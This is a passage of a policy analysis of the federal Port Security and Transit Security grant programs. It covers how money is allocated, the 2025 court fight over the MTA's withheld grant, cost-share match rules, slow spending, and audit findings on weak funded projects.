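| Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority | 6.2 | 7.0% |
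| Los Angeles County Metropolitan Transportation Authority | 4.4 | 5.0% |
| Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority | 4.1 | 4.6% |
| The other 17 agencies | 12.3 | 14.0% |

The top eight agencies get 86 percent of transit security money, while the top eight port areas received 56 percent of port grants from 2018 to 2024. Transit money is more concentrated because ridership is the main measure of consequence, and a few old rail systems carry a large share of the country's passengers. If risk is that concentrated, a national competition may not be worth the effort, since it would mostly confirm that New York ranks first. Fixed amounts also address the agencies' old complaint about planning, provided that DHS keeps them fairly stable. The drawback is that DHS can't move money from a mediocre project in New York to an excellent one in Denver.

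The programs also differ in whether they support day-to-day policing. The Port program's six national goals for 2024 had no category for operations, but the Transit program has one. Transit agencies can use grants to pay officers overtime for counterterrorism patrols and to set up or keep three kinds of specialized team. For 2026 the yearly limits are $150,000 for an explosives-detection dog and its handler, $500,000 for a four-person anti-terrorism team, and $600,000 for a mobile explosives-screening team.

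Police work received about 40 percent of transit grant money from 2015 to 2021. There is good reason to allow this spending, because subways can't be fenced off, but patrols protect passengers only while they are funded. The 2007 law that governs the program limits the share of grant money that can go to operating costs, and DHS requires any agency that wants a police team to submit a five-year plan for funding it after the grant ends. Small agencies may be unable to fund even one team. At the maximum rate, a dog team costs $450,000 over three years, more than the entire 2026 allocation of Dallas, Minneapolis or Orange County, California.

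### New York's 2025 grant

For fiscal 2025, FEMA had set aside $33,898,500 for the MTA, about 40 percent of the program's $83.7 million. The MTA had consistently received the program's largest grants, Courthouse News Service reported. At the end of September 2025, FEMA told the MTA it would get nothing because "it is based in a Sanctuary Jurisdiction city", according to Streetsblog NYC's *Judge orders Trump admin to hand over 34 million in security grant* (2025). Sanctuary jurisdictions limit their cooperation with federal immigration enforcement. On his first day in office, President Trump had directed DHS to withhold federal funds from them.

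New York State sued on 30 September, the last day of the fiscal year. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of New York v. Noem*, a case summary and docket, the state argued that the decision was unreasoned and violated the 2007 law, which requires DHS to choose recipients "based solely on risk". It also argued that DHS had exceeded its legal powers and violated the constitutional principle that states are equal. The MTA was the only applicant that FEMA had turned down.

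The government replied that the case was moot because the funds had lapsed on 30 September and FEMA had already committed all of them to other recipients. It also argued that making sure recipients enforce federal immigration law was a "rational reason" to deny them money. It didn't claim that New York's risk had fallen. Both sides agreed that the city's sanctuary policies were the only reason for the decision, Streetsblog NYC reported.

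On 1 October, Judge Lewis Kaplan of the federal district court in Manhattan temporarily blocked DHS from giving away the MTA's share. Two days later the administration restored $187 million in other New York security funding. White House officials said DHS had cut that money without the president's approval, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *State of New York sues DHS Secretary Noem to prevent recission*, which cites *The New York Times*. On 6 October, government lawyers were still defending DHS's decision in the transit case.

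Kaplan ruled for the state on 16 October. He called withholding the money "arbitrary, capricious, and a blatant violation of the law" and ordered DHS and FEMA to award the full $33,898,500, then promptly reimburse the MTA's allowable costs. He based his decision only on the state's first argument. The docket listed no appeal as of 16 November 2026.

The law that Kaplan enforced requires DHS to use risk but doesn't prescribe a formula. DHS lost quickly because it gave, in writing, a reason unrelated to risk. If it had instead halved the weight of rail ridership, the MTA would also have lost money, but the state would have had to show that the new weight was unreasonable. That case would be much harder to win, especially against a model whose weights had no recorded justification until January 2025.

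In the 2021 round, officials moved money to lower-risk agencies under the same "solely on risk" rule. Nobody sued, and the consequence was a critical audit. FEMA later told GAO that the Secretary still had discretion over the grants, based on risk.

The timing of the awards also weakens the rule. FEMA turned the MTA down as the fiscal year was ending, and the state sued the same day. If an agency had taken a week to sue, the money might no longer have been legally available. DHS also scheduled the 2026 awards for 30 September, the last day of the fiscal year.

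DHS put the MTA back on the list for 2026, but its terms allow FEMA to end an award that no longer serves "agency priorities", even if the priorities changed after the award. Supporting immigration enforcement is one of this year's priorities. The terms also require recipients to comply with presidential orders on grants, although courts in California and Illinois have blocked that condition for the local governments that sued over it. Kaplan ruled on the denial of a grant and didn't have to decide whether DHS could award one based on risk and then cancel it for another reason.

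## What does requiring recipients to pay a share achieve?

A transit agency on DHS's list can buy a $400,000 camera system without spending its own money. A port authority has to pay $100,000 toward the same system, and a company in the port may have to pay $200,000. This contribution is called a match, or cost share. It makes federal money go further, since a public agency adds $1 of its own for every $3 of port grant money. It is harder to show whether the match leads ports to spend more on security than they otherwise would.

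### The 2026 rules

For 2026, DHS requires public agencies and nonprofits to pay 25 percent of a port project's cost, and for-profit companies to pay 50 percent. A company pays only 25 percent if the Captain of the Port certifies that the project benefits the whole port, as a shared camera system or a response boat might.

| Who buys the $400,000 system | Match | Recipient pays | Grant pays |
|---|---|---|---|
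| Public agency or nonprofit | 25% | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| Company, for its own terminal | 50% | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Company, with a port-wide benefit | 25% | $100,000 | $300,000 |

The Port of Oakland reported a larger example from an earlier grant: it paid $1,181,250 toward three projects with a total budget of $4,725,000.

The match has to be in cash and can't come from another federal grant. Routine running costs, such as regular patrols, don't normally count toward it. The recipient also pays for any overruns. If the $400,000 system costs $450,000, a public agency pays $150,000, or a third of the total. If it costs only $360,000, the agency's share falls to $90,000.

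DHS makes four exceptions:

- A recipient pays nothing if all its projects in a port area together cost $25,000 or less.
- Training police and other public safety staff to enforce security zones, where the Coast Guard restricts access, needs no match.
- Public bodies in American Samoa, Guam, the Northern Mariana Islands and the U.S. Virgin Islands are excused from up to $200,000 of match.
- A recipient that falls into serious financial difficulty after the award can ask for a waiver.

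The small-project exception creates an odd threshold. A company pays nothing toward a $25,000 project but $13,000 toward a $26,000 one. Above the threshold, a project must cost $50,000 to receive the same $25,000 in federal money.

The Transit program doesn't require recipients to pay a share, and DHS tells agencies that contributing voluntarily won't improve their chances of getting a grant. If the program required recipients to pay 25 percent of project costs, New York's MTA would have to add about $10.6 million to its $31.7 million grant. It isn't obvious why the Port and Transit programs should differ, since a subway serves its own city at least as much as a port does.

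### How the match came and went

The Maritime Transportation Security Act capped federal funding at 75 percent of a project's cost, except for projects of $25,000 or less. But recipients in the first rounds didn't have to pay a share, because Congress funded those rounds under spending laws that didn't require it. GAO objected in 2003 that federal money was therefore reaching fewer projects than it could, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Port Security Grant Program* (2005).

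DHS first required companies to pay a share, set at half in the 2005 round, after the Inspector General questioned grants to firms that could afford their own security. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Follow Up Review of the Port Security Grant Program* (2006) noted that public agencies still paid nothing. Their match began with the 2006 round, probably because Congress first funded the Act's own grant program in October 2005. The legal cap is the same for all applicants, so DHS chose to set the higher rate for companies.

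| Fiscal year | Public agencies | Companies | Form of payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002–2004 | none | none | – |
| 2005 | none | 50% | cash |
| 2006–2008 | 25% | 50% | cash |
| 2009 | 25% | 50% | cash or in-kind |
| 2009 stimulus, 2010, 2011 | none | none | – |
| 2012 | 25% | 50% | cash or in-kind |
| 2026 | 25% | 50%, or 25% for a port-wide benefit | cash |

An in-kind contribution is something other than money, such as staff time or equipment.

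Congress dropped the match requirement for the stimulus money and then for the 2010 and 2011 rounds. Security Sales & Integration's *Congress Drops Local Match Requirement for Port Security Funds* (2009) reported that ports were now expected to spend more on protection.

FEMA's *PSGP Program Guidance* for the 2012 round restored the cost match at its old rates. MTSA News (2012) reported the change on 17 February 2012, the day DHS published that year's terms. DHS also cut the program's funding by 59 percent, so the grants shrank just as ports had to start paying a share again. The American Association of Port Authorities and the Security Industry Association asked DHS to reconsider the amounts or to waive the match on earlier grants, according to Security Today's *SIA, AAPA Urge DHS to Reconsider Port Allocations* (2012).

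### Does a match make grants add to local spending?

In 2010 Senator Frank Lautenberg of New Jersey complained to GAO that the match was holding up security projects at the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey. GAO defended the match in its reply, published in *Maritime Security* (2010).

GAO argued mainly that a match encourages recipients to add federal money to their own security spending. If grants cover the full cost, a port may rely on them and use its own money for other things. GAO also argued that much of the benefit is local. A working port supports the regional economy and earns profits for the companies in it, so local governments and companies have reason to help protect it.

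GAO acknowledged that policymakers disagree about whether federal money should replace local money, and that some think this is reasonable where a local government is poor. GAO suggested that a sliding scale could set each applicant's share of the cost according to its ability to pay.

The local benefits of security projects are a good reason for ports to pay part of the cost, whatever effect the match has on their spending. The argument that a match adds to local spending is weaker, because a match guarantees only that the recipient pays part of the cost, and the recipient might have paid all of it without the grant.

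Suppose three companies are each considering a $400,000 fence. They differ only in how much the fence is worth to them:

| Value of the fence to the company | No grant | Grant with a 50% match | Grant for the full cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | Builds | Builds and saves $200,000 | Builds and saves $400,000 |
| $300,000 | Doesn't build | Builds | Builds |
| $150,000 | Doesn't build | Doesn't build | Builds |

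With a 50 percent match, the grant program pays half the cost of two fences, but the company that values its fence at $500,000 would have built it anyway. Evaluators call the security that exists only because of a grant its additionality. Here, the additionality is one fence, for $400,000 of federal money. FEMA couldn't tell from the match which of the two successful applicants needed the grant, because both pay $200,000 and both end up with a fence.

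The match screens out the company that values the fence at only $150,000, which saves money if the fence is useless. But if the company stores chemicals near a residential area, the fence may be worth far more to the neighbors than to the company, and a subsidy is most useful in such cases. The lower rate for port-wide projects helps, because at 25 percent the company would pay $100,000 and would build the fence.

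The Act requires security plans, and if a company's plan calls for a fence, the company has to build it with or without a grant. Congress designed the Act's grants partly to offset such costs, so it intended them to replace private spending to some extent. Grants for security beyond the legal minimum are more likely to fund work that would not have happened otherwise, but a match may discourage applications for these projects most. Local grant managers told GAO for its 2011 audit that facility owners who already met the requirements were reluctant to put their own money into extra projects.

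A refinery owned by a Fortune 500 company received almost $1 million in the 2005 round for fencing and surveillance, and matched it in full. The company had recently reported a quarterly profit of more than $1.2 billion, so it could clearly have paid for the whole project, though that doesn't prove it would have. The DHS Office of Inspector General recommended making companies show how a grant would enhance their own security investments. DHS replied that all applicants in the next round would have to describe what would happen with and without the project. That comes closer to measuring what a grant achieves, but it leaves out whether the applicant would do the project without one. Applicants asked that directly would have an obvious reason to say no. A better test would be to check how many rejected applicants later built their projects anyway.

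Another safeguard is a maintenance-of-effort rule, which requires recipients to keep up their existing spending. Suppose a port authority spends $2 million a year on security and wins a $300,000 grant for the $400,000 camera system. It could take its $100,000 match out of the $2 million by cutting guards' overtime. It would then meet the match requirement without spending any more of its own money on security. A maintenance-of-effort rule could require it to keep spending $2 million on its other security and pay the match on top.

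When Congress funded the first round of grants in 2002, it intended the money to add to what ports were already spending on security, not replace it, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General. In the 2026 port announcement, however, DHS marks maintenance of effort, a requirement that recipients keep up their own spending, as "Not Applicable". The restrictions on routine costs make it harder for a port to count existing spending as its match, but they don't stop it from cutting its security budget elsewhere.

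The Transit program has no maintenance-of-effort rule either, and its fixed amounts make it easier for agencies to plan a cut in their own security spending. Even under such a rule, an agency that had planned to raise its security budget by $400,000 could keep the budget flat, use a grant instead, and still comply.

### Why did money with a match go unused?

The best evidence on how a match affects demand comes from GAO's 2011 audit. At the time, the highest-risk port areas received fixed amounts, often before anyone had chosen the projects, and a local organization called a fiduciary agent managed the money. GAO counted how much of it the port areas had not assigned to projects by September 2011. Money is assigned to projects before it is drawn down.

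| Round | Match | Awarded ($ million) | Unused ($ million) | Share unused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 supplementary | Yes | 66.0 | 10.3 | 15.6% |
| 2008 | Yes | 220.8 | 47.2 | 21.4% |
| 2009 | Yes | 217.8 | 52.2 | 24.0% |
| **All match rounds** | **Yes** | **504.6** | **109.7** | **21.8%** |
| 2010 | No | 173.1 | 6.1 | 3.5% |

The 2010 money had by far the least left over, even though it was the newest and port areas had had the least time to assign it. If the rounds that required a match had done as well, about $92 million less would have been unused.

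Fiduciary agents in 8 of the 11 port areas that GAO studied said demand for grants was weaker when recipients had to pay a share, especially in 2008 and 2009. Federal payments were so slow that applicants struggled to keep their share in their budgets while they waited. One agent had to ask for proposals three times to use up her area's 2008 money. In another port area, applicants asked for twice the money available in 2011, when they didn't have to pay a share, while more than $9 million from 2008 and 2009 was unused.

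This last case is persuasive because both kinds of money were available in the same place at the same time. Still, at least four other things could have widened the gap between the rounds:

- **Late plans.** The highest-risk port areas needed an approved plan for reducing risk across the port before they could submit projects. Plans were due by May 2008, but only 3 of the 11 areas met that deadline, and the last plan wasn't approved until September 2009. This delayed the match rounds but not 2010, whose terms came out that December. But even the last area had two years to catch up before GAO took its figures.
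- **A new deadline.** Before 2010, port areas could take as long as they liked to choose projects. For the 2010 round, FEMA required them to submit projects within 45 days of the initial application deadline. That would have reduced unused money even with a match.
- **The recession.** Some applicants couldn't afford their share during the downturn. All four rounds were open in the same weak economy, so the recession can't explain the gap without the match, but it probably made the match a bigger obstacle than it would be in normal times.
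- **Free money nearby.** Applicants could choose among open rounds, and some delayed their projects to see whether the next round would have a match. Some of them would presumably have paid if there had been no free alternative.

The new deadline is the most serious problem for the comparison, because it began in the same round as the waiver and applied directly to what GAO was measuring. GAO's figures and interviews together show that ports preferred grants with no match when they could get them, but this evidence probably overstates how much a permanent match would reduce demand.

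They also don't show whether the missing projects were worthwhile. The match was working if ports dropped projects they considered nearly worthless rather than pay a quarter of the cost, but it was doing harm if they lacked the cash for important ones. The fiduciary agents' accounts suggest that both happened to some extent. One agent complained about the match in a bad economy but still supported it in general because it ensured that local organizations were committed to their projects.

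FEMA now awards each port grant for specific projects, so money can't go unused in this way. If the match deters a port, the port doesn't apply, which is much harder for an auditor to see.

### Getting a waiver

The Secretary of Homeland Security may reduce or remove the match if a project deserves support and can't go ahead without more federal money. In 2011 a request had to pass through 22 steps:

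| Stage of review | Steps | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| FEMA program staff and grant managers | 5 | 74 days, including the next stage |
| Leaders of FEMA's grants directorate | 6 | included above |
| FEMA's senior officials, up to its Administrator | 5 | 52 days, including the next stage |
| DHS headquarters, from its lawyers to the Secretary's office | 6 | included above |

FEMA had told fiduciary agents to expect a decision about 30 days after they submitted all the paperwork. The average was 126 days, and the slowest approval took 268.

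Senator Lautenberg was right that the process was long, but wrong that it rarely succeeded. By GAO's count, FEMA had received 31 requests since July 2009, of which DHS had approved 22 and denied one. Applicants had withdrawn two, and six were pending. The only denial came in the first half of the process, and senior officials never overturned a recommendation to approve, so the last 11 steps added 52 days without changing any decisions.

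The delays still affected which projects went forward. One fiduciary agent said her local review team, including the Captain of the Port, would be unlikely to recommend a project that depended on a waiver. Another said the slow process was one reason for the low interest in 2009 money. The approval rate may therefore be high partly because weaker cases never reached FEMA.

In January 2012, FEMA revised its process for waiving the cost share (Harman, *Update to Port Security Grant Program (PSGP) Cost-Share Waiver Process*, 2012). That year DHS also ordered ports to spend or reassign their older grants by September or lose them. Maritime Professional reported that ports could in some cases have the cost share reduced or removed, but that few had tried to keep their grants, partly because local budgets were tight.

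DHS still refers applicants to the 2012 bulletin, but for 2026 it will consider a waiver only after an award and for new financial hardship. A port that loses a major tenant after winning a grant might qualify, but one that has always been too poor to pay 25 percent would not. A sliding scale would help that second port most. Without one, it has to find the money or limit its projects to a total of $25,000.

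## What was bought, and how quickly was the money spent?

GAO found in its 2025 audit that 59 percent of the port grant money FEMA awarded from 2021 to 2024 went to boats, cameras and cybersecurity. Figures this detailed begin in 2021, when the Coast Guard started sorting applications by project type.

| Type of port project, 2021–2024 | Projects | Awarded ($ million) | Share | Average award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
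| Response vessels | 306 | 88.2 | 23% | $288,000 |
| Surveillance cameras | 321 | 76.1 | 20% | $237,000 |
| Cybersecurity | 197 | 64.0 | 16% | $325,000 |
| Everything else | 714 | 161.7 | 41% | $226,000 |
| **Total** | **1,538** | **390.0** | **100%** | **$254,000** |

The vessel category includes new boats as well as new engines and electronics for old ones. "Everything else" includes radios, fences, training, exercises and drones.

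In the first three rounds of grants, in 2002 and 2003, 39 percent of the money went to fences, barriers and screening equipment, 25 percent to cameras and lighting, and 24 percent to gates and identification systems, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General. Boats and vehicles together got less than 3 percent. Ports were then preparing to meet the new requirements of the Maritime Transportation Security Act, and many probably needed basic barriers first. Most of the recent awards have gone to public agencies, which include the police and fire departments that run patrol boats and fire boats.

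Some of the cybersecurity money protects ship-to-shore cranes, which lift containers off ships. One Chinese company made an estimated 209 of the cranes working in American ports in 2024. That year, Coast Guard specialists examined Chinese-made cranes at seven ports and found weak passwords, outdated software and poorly separated networks, but no sign of an active attack. FEMA funded 11 crane projects in 2023 and 2024, including a software upgrade. GAO found none in the project titles and descriptions for the previous two years. Federal agencies began warning about Chinese hacking of critical infrastructure in 2023, so this funding followed the warnings fairly quickly.

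### Police teams and equipment for transit

The Transit program awarded $614 million for 437 projects from 2015 to 2021. The grants ranged from $6,000 to $9.7 million. Law enforcement received $245.2 million and equipment $211.5 million:

| Purpose of transit grants, 2015–2021 | Awarded ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Law enforcement: keeping existing specialized teams | 139.4 | 23% |
| Law enforcement: overtime and extra patrols | 65.0 | 11% |
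| Law enforcement: new specialized teams | 40.8 | 7% |
| Equipment: cameras and video systems | 83.3 | 14% |
| Equipment: cybersecurity | 39.3 | 6% |
| Equipment: all other | 88.9 | 14% |
| Infrastructure | 55.7 | 9% |
| Training and exercises | 45.8 | 7% |
| Public awareness campaigns | 34.6 | 6% |
| Planning | 21.1 | 3% |

GAO's 2023 audit lists the camera figure as $8.3 million, but the audit's equipment total adds up only if that figure is $83.3 million.

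The largest share went to existing police teams, such as explosives-detection dogs and their handlers. This matched the priorities of 12 of the 23 transit agencies that won grants in 2021, which told GAO that they put law enforcement first when they apply. Cybersecurity got 6 percent, although cyberattacks were the threat that the 23 agencies named most often.

The equipment ranged from login software to intrusion detectors. One agency fenced a yard where it stores and maintains buses. GAO could not classify another $42.5 million, a fifth of the equipment money, because the project descriptions were too mixed or too vague, some of them little more than "facility hardening".

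Only 21 grants paid for infrastructure, such as permanent vehicle barriers. Nearly half of the agencies said they avoided requesting projects that would use a large part of the program's budget. Most also had other security funding. For example, agencies generally have to spend 1 percent of their main federal transit grants on security. Congress provided $33.5 billion for those grants over 2022 to 2026, so the rule should produce roughly $67 million a year, not far below the Transit program's own budget.

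### Where the port money went

Eight port areas received $383.5 million of the $690 million in port grants from 2018 to 2024:

| Port area | Awarded, 2018–2024 ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| New York-New Jersey | 128.7 | 18.6% |
| Los Angeles-Long Beach | 60.7 | 8.8% |
| Houston-Galveston | 47.2 | 6.8% |
| New Orleans | 33.4 | 4.8% |
| San Francisco Bay | 33.2 | 4.8% |
| Delaware Bay | 28.2 | 4.1% |
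| Puget Sound | 26.9 | 3.9% |
| Sabine-Neches River | 25.2 | 3.7% |

New York-New Jersey received the most on GAO's list, an average of about $18 million a year. Escanaba, on Lake Michigan, received the least, $2,995 over seven years. Another $8.7 million went to 31 projects outside any port area.

### How much had recipients spent?

Auditors checked three times between 2004 and 2011, and each time recipients had used less than a quarter of the money:

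| Program and date | Awarded ($ million) | Spent or drawn down ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Port program, September 2004 | 515 | 106.9 | 21% |
| Transit program, February 2009 | 755 | 21.5 | 3% |
| Port program, September 2011 | 1,676 | 394.9 | 23.6% |

These totals include recent grants, which ports wouldn't be expected to have spent in full yet. The oldest grants are a fairer test, and that money was also spent late. Congress wanted the first round of port money spent by September 2003, but the DHS Office of Inspector General found that 39 percent was still unspent in April 2004. A month before the 2006 transit grants were due to end in March 2009, agencies had spent less than 6 percent of the money, according to figures in GAO's 2009 audit.

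By September 2011, recipients had drawn down 23.6 percent of the port money. They could use another 52.1 percent but hadn't yet claimed it. The remaining 24.3 percent, or $408 million, was unavailable, so recipients couldn't start work with it. Some of this was on hold until FEMA finished its reviews, and port areas hadn't assigned the rest to projects. Much of the unassigned money came from rounds that required a match.

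### Why was spending so slow?

One transit agency won $4 million from the 2006 round for a center to coordinate its response to security incidents. GAO reported that the agency didn't get permission to start until 11 June 2008. By then it had less than 10 months left of a 30-month grant period, so it asked for an extension to June 2010.

Officials often awarded money before anyone had settled what it would buy. The DHS Office of Inspector General wrote that projects in the early port rounds "were rarely ready to be initiated at the time of award". Applicants then had to negotiate the details with a program office that had one full-time employee overseeing 811 projects.

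The Transit program had a similar problem. Regions in the upper risk tier received an allocation before negotiating projects with TSA, while agencies in the lower tier competed for grants by proposing specific projects. For 2006 grants, upper-tier agencies waited an average of 20.3 months after the award for permission to start, while lower-tier agencies waited 7.6 months. For the main 2007 round, the averages were 9.2 and 1.8 months.

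Port grants show the same pattern. Groups I and II, which had fixed amounts from a supplementary round in 2007 onward, spent more slowly than the ports that competed. GAO's 2011 figures cover awards from 2006 to 2010:

| Port areas | Drawn down | Available but not drawn down | Unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group I (highest risk) | 17.4% | 56.2% | 26.3% |
| Group II | 20.6% | 52.3% | 27.1% |
| Group III | 56.4% | 33.8% | 9.8% |
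| Ports outside the risk model | 54.5% | 36.2% | 9.3% |

Group III had more time on average to spend its money, because its share of the program fell from 15 percent in 2007 to about 5 percent afterwards. But ports outside the risk model had a fairly steady share, and they had still drawn down three times as large a proportion of their money as Group I. Smaller ports may also have had simpler projects, so the way FEMA awarded the money may not explain the whole difference. Still, in both programs, applicants who had to choose their projects first spent their money faster.

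Port-wide plans added to the delay. In 2007 FEMA began to favor shared systems, such as radios that work across a whole port, over fences for single facilities. It required plans from the highest-risk port areas, but most were late, and FEMA's review panel delayed them further by meeting only every two months. The Columbia-Snake River area, in the Pacific Northwest, couldn't submit any projects for more than two years after FEMA announced the requirement. By then, four rounds of grants were open at once.

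Environmental reviews also delayed projects. Federal law requires FEMA to consider the environmental effects of projects it funds. When FEMA took over the transit grants in April 2007, it found that the staff knew little about how to manage these reviews. In March 2009, 72 transit projects worth $88 million from the 2006 and 2007 rounds were still under review at FEMA, many of them for environmental reasons. Port grants had the same problem, and managers in 5 of the 11 port areas GAO studied complained about it.

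FEMA simplified the reviews in 2010 by identifying projects with no environmental impact, such as planning, classroom training and portable equipment. In 2011 it set a target of 15 to 25 days for the initial review, and up to a year for projects likely to do environmental harm. Some port managers noticed an improvement, but GAO couldn't confirm it because FEMA's staff kept records in separate spreadsheets with many dates missing.

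Recipients caused some delays themselves. Some transit agencies needed approval from their boards or state legislatures, which weren't always in session. Congress added to the disruption when it barred DHS from requiring matching funds for 2008 and 2009 transit grants. The change saved agencies money, but some had to redo their budgets or projects.

### FEMA's defense

FEMA officials said draw-down figures understate progress. The grants are reimbursements, and a port buying cameras, for example, might not pay its contractor until they are working. It may then wait until the end of the grant period to claim the money, because of its accounting system or because local officials have to approve the claim. In January 2011 FEMA asked recipients to draw down money at least every quarter where possible. Draw-downs from some rounds rose at first and then leveled off.

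Reimbursement is a good reason not to treat the 23.6 percent as a measure of completed work, but it can't explain the 24.3 percent that recipients weren't allowed to use. Together, the two figures mean that projects under way or finished accounted for between 24 and 76 percent of the money. Reimbursement also doesn't explain the gap between groups of ports, since all of them had to incur costs before claiming.

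Port grants now go to specific projects from the start, which removes one major cause of delay. But GAO's 2025 audit counts awards rather than draw-downs, so it doesn't show how much faster ports now spend the money.

The Transit program has moved the other way, with fixed amounts for 2026 that are close to the arrangement that left upper-tier agencies waiting 20 months in 2006. Delays may be shorter this time because FEMA has more experience with the reviews, but agencies that haven't chosen their projects will lose part of their three or four years to planning.

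A newer risk is that DHS will stop paying. In February 2025 it paused payments on all the grant money it had committed, according to GAO's *DHS Grants*, released in September 2026. By the end of September 2025 it had also canceled 362 grants and withdrawn about $1 billion. These figures cover all DHS grants, and 215 of the canceled grants were FEMA's. A pause is especially hard on recipients of reimbursement grants, who may already have paid their contractors.

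### Who pays when the equipment wears out?

About 9 percent of port grant money from 2021 to 2024, or roughly $35 million, went to maintaining existing capabilities. Galveston's 2026 grants will help it maintain its security systems and buy smart padlocks, according to Cruise Industry News' *Port Galveston Strengthening Security with $1.18M Federal Grants* (2026). But port users told GAO that it can be hard to get money to replace old cameras, servers and software.

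If half of the roughly $2.5 billion in port grants through 2011 bought equipment that lasts 15 years, replacing it at the original prices would cost about $83 million a year. The program's entire 2026 budget is $95 million.

The move from fences to electronics makes the problem worse, because a fence can last for decades. Port users in one location said that replacing a server or software package every few years can be cheaper than paying someone to keep the old one running. A port that wins a cybersecurity grant may therefore need new money soon after the three-year grant period ends.

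It isn't obvious that the federal government should pay for all this upkeep. If local budgets cover it, more grant money is left for ports with unmet needs. But a port that can't afford the upkeep will eventually lose the protection the grant bought. The Transit program has handled this differently, at least for police, by spending more than three times as much on keeping existing teams as on creating new ones. That preserves the patrols but leaves less money for anything new.

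Large boats are the hardest to replace. In one port, a grant-funded fire boat is nearing the end of its useful life after about 15 years in salt water. Port users there told GAO that getting another through the program would be nearly impossible, because prices have risen while the program has shrunk. Federal law also limits the grant for most equipment projects to $1 million. Under that limit, if a new fire boat cost $4 million, the port would have to pay $3 million itself, instead of the $1 million it would pay under the normal 25 percent match.

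## Were the funded projects worthwhile, and should private companies have been paid?

Fewer than one in five applicants won a grant in the Port program's second round, in June 2003, according to Government Executive's *Making Waves* (2003). Despite this competition, the DHS Office of Inspector General reported in January 2005 that many winning projects in the second and third rounds were not strong. By its count, the program's own reviewers had rated nearly a third of the winning projects below average.

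### How reviewers rated the winners

Local teams from the Coast Guard and the Maritime Administration first ranked the applications in each of 45 zones. A national board of up to 12 officials then sorted all the applications into three priority groups. It scored the top group, called Priority I, on six criteria:

1. whether the site was in the highest risk category
2. whether the project addressed a critical security need
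3. how much the project would reduce risk
4. what state and local bodies had already done, and whether federal help was appropriate
5. whether the plan was comprehensive and detailed
6. cost-effectiveness

A single evaluator scored each of the six criteria from 1 (unsatisfactory) to 5 (excellent), so a project's total could range from 6 to 30. The program had no passing mark, so the Inspector General set one by defining "average" as 18 points, the total for a project rated satisfactory on every criterion.

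| | Round two | Round three | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects funded | 369 | 442 | 811 |
| Scored below 18 | 29 (8%) | 229 (52%) | 258 (32%) |
| Grants to those projects ($ million) | 7.7 | 59.2 | 67 |
| Marginal or worse on at least one of the first three criteria | 87 (24%) | 216 (49%) | 303 (37%) |
| In the bottom half of the local ranking | 112 (30%) | 180 (41%) | 292 (36%) |

The $67 million was about a fifth of the money awarded in the two rounds, so the weak projects tended to be smaller.

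Round three looks much worse than round two, and one likely reason is that the scores had almost no effect on who won. The program funded 442 of the 452 projects the board scored in that round. Nearly all the selection happened earlier, when the board decided which applications belonged in Priority I.

One grant of more than $180,000 paid for lighting at a small, remote facility that received fewer than 20 ships a year. The local team wrote that security improvements there would have "minimal impact". The national board gave the project 10 points out of 30 and ranked it 449th of 452. The reviewers all seem to have considered it weak, and nobody recorded why it should be funded.

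Another grant, of more than $25,000, bought video surveillance and alarms for a luxurious entertainment complex with gaming facilities, restaurants, a hotel and a spa. The complex already had cameras and alarms, but the applicant said they didn't adequately cover the area around a passenger vessel and some vulnerable parts of the buildings. The local team ranked the project last of 61, but the national board ranked it 44th of 452 despite rating its risk reduction as marginal.

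A crowded complex with a passenger vessel is a plausible target, so the request wasn't absurd. But a business like this needs cameras and alarms anyway, and the Inspector General thought the company should have bought them itself. With a minimum score of 18, this project would almost certainly still have been funded, because nearly half of the round's winners scored at least 18 and it ranked near the top.

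Some of the 258 projects were probably better than their low scores. One grant of more than $250,000, for example, went to gates, fencing and cameras at a site next to a sulfuric acid plant. The local team called the project the second-highest priority in the port, but the national board gave it 8 points and didn't explain why. Still, an official who knew the board's deliberations well told the Inspector General that one-third to perhaps two-thirds of the projects in each round fell short of what the board considered meaningful. The count of 258 is at the low end of that range.

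### Projects that had already lost

After round two, DHS had another $75 million for ports from the Urban Area Security Initiative, a separate program for large cities at high risk. Officials chose 14 port areas and set an amount for each before they looked at any projects. TSA then used each amount to fund projects that had just failed to win a grant in round two.

Reviewers had put 82 of the 86 projects that won this money in Priority II, the group that the program didn't intend to fund. Local teams had ranked 39 of the 86 in the bottom quarter. The costs of the projects in each port area had to add up to the area's fixed amount, so TSA sometimes passed over a higher-ranked project for one whose cost fit the total better.

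One port got more than $595,000 for a fireboat that the local team said would be "nice" but would not reduce the physical threat of an attack. Another got more than $1 million for crash barriers, although the port handled only automobiles and the local team thought the barriers were mainly meant to prevent theft.

The Inspector General wrote that reviewers had found the 82 projects didn't merit funding. That is somewhat harsher than the board's definition of Priority II, an acceptable approach that might need more detail. DHS replied that TSA had recommended the projects and that the two offices had coordinated closely. That doesn't answer the objection, since the agencies could coordinate well and still fund the wrong projects. Once officials had promised a port a fixed sum, they had to spend it on whatever applications were left.

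The urban program also couldn't pay for construction, so eight applicants had to revise their projects. The reviewers from TSA, the Coast Guard and the Maritime Administration never saw the revised versions.

### Why weak projects won

Officials were under pressure to spend each round's whole appropriation. They didn't dispute that the board had moved some projects up from Priority II only because money was left. The Inspector General recommended a minimum score for funding and a change in the law to keep unspent money available indefinitely. Without that change in the law, a minimum score could have forced officials to return money that Congress wanted ports to have.

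They also wanted to reach as many applicants as possible. In round three they capped the amount for each project and each applicant, and a board of three executives cut funding for 127 of the 442 winners. TSA officials said this moved the program away from large projects toward many small ones.

Congress was partly responsible, because its laws set different criteria for awarding the grants. The law that funded them called for a competition among critical national seaports, while the Maritime Transportation Security Act called for a "fair and equitable" allocation to help with the costs it imposed. The program defined a critical seaport so broadly that almost any facility with many passengers or hazardous cargo could qualify, and it set no minimum for either. Ferry ports on Nantucket and Martha's Vineyard received grants.

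Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that campaigns against wasteful spending, blamed politics. It noted that New York handled 12 percent of the nation's cargo but got 7 percent of the previous year's port grants. Cargo is a crude measure of risk, but the comparison suggests the money was spread thinly. The conflicting laws and the pressure to spend could have produced that result without political favoritism.

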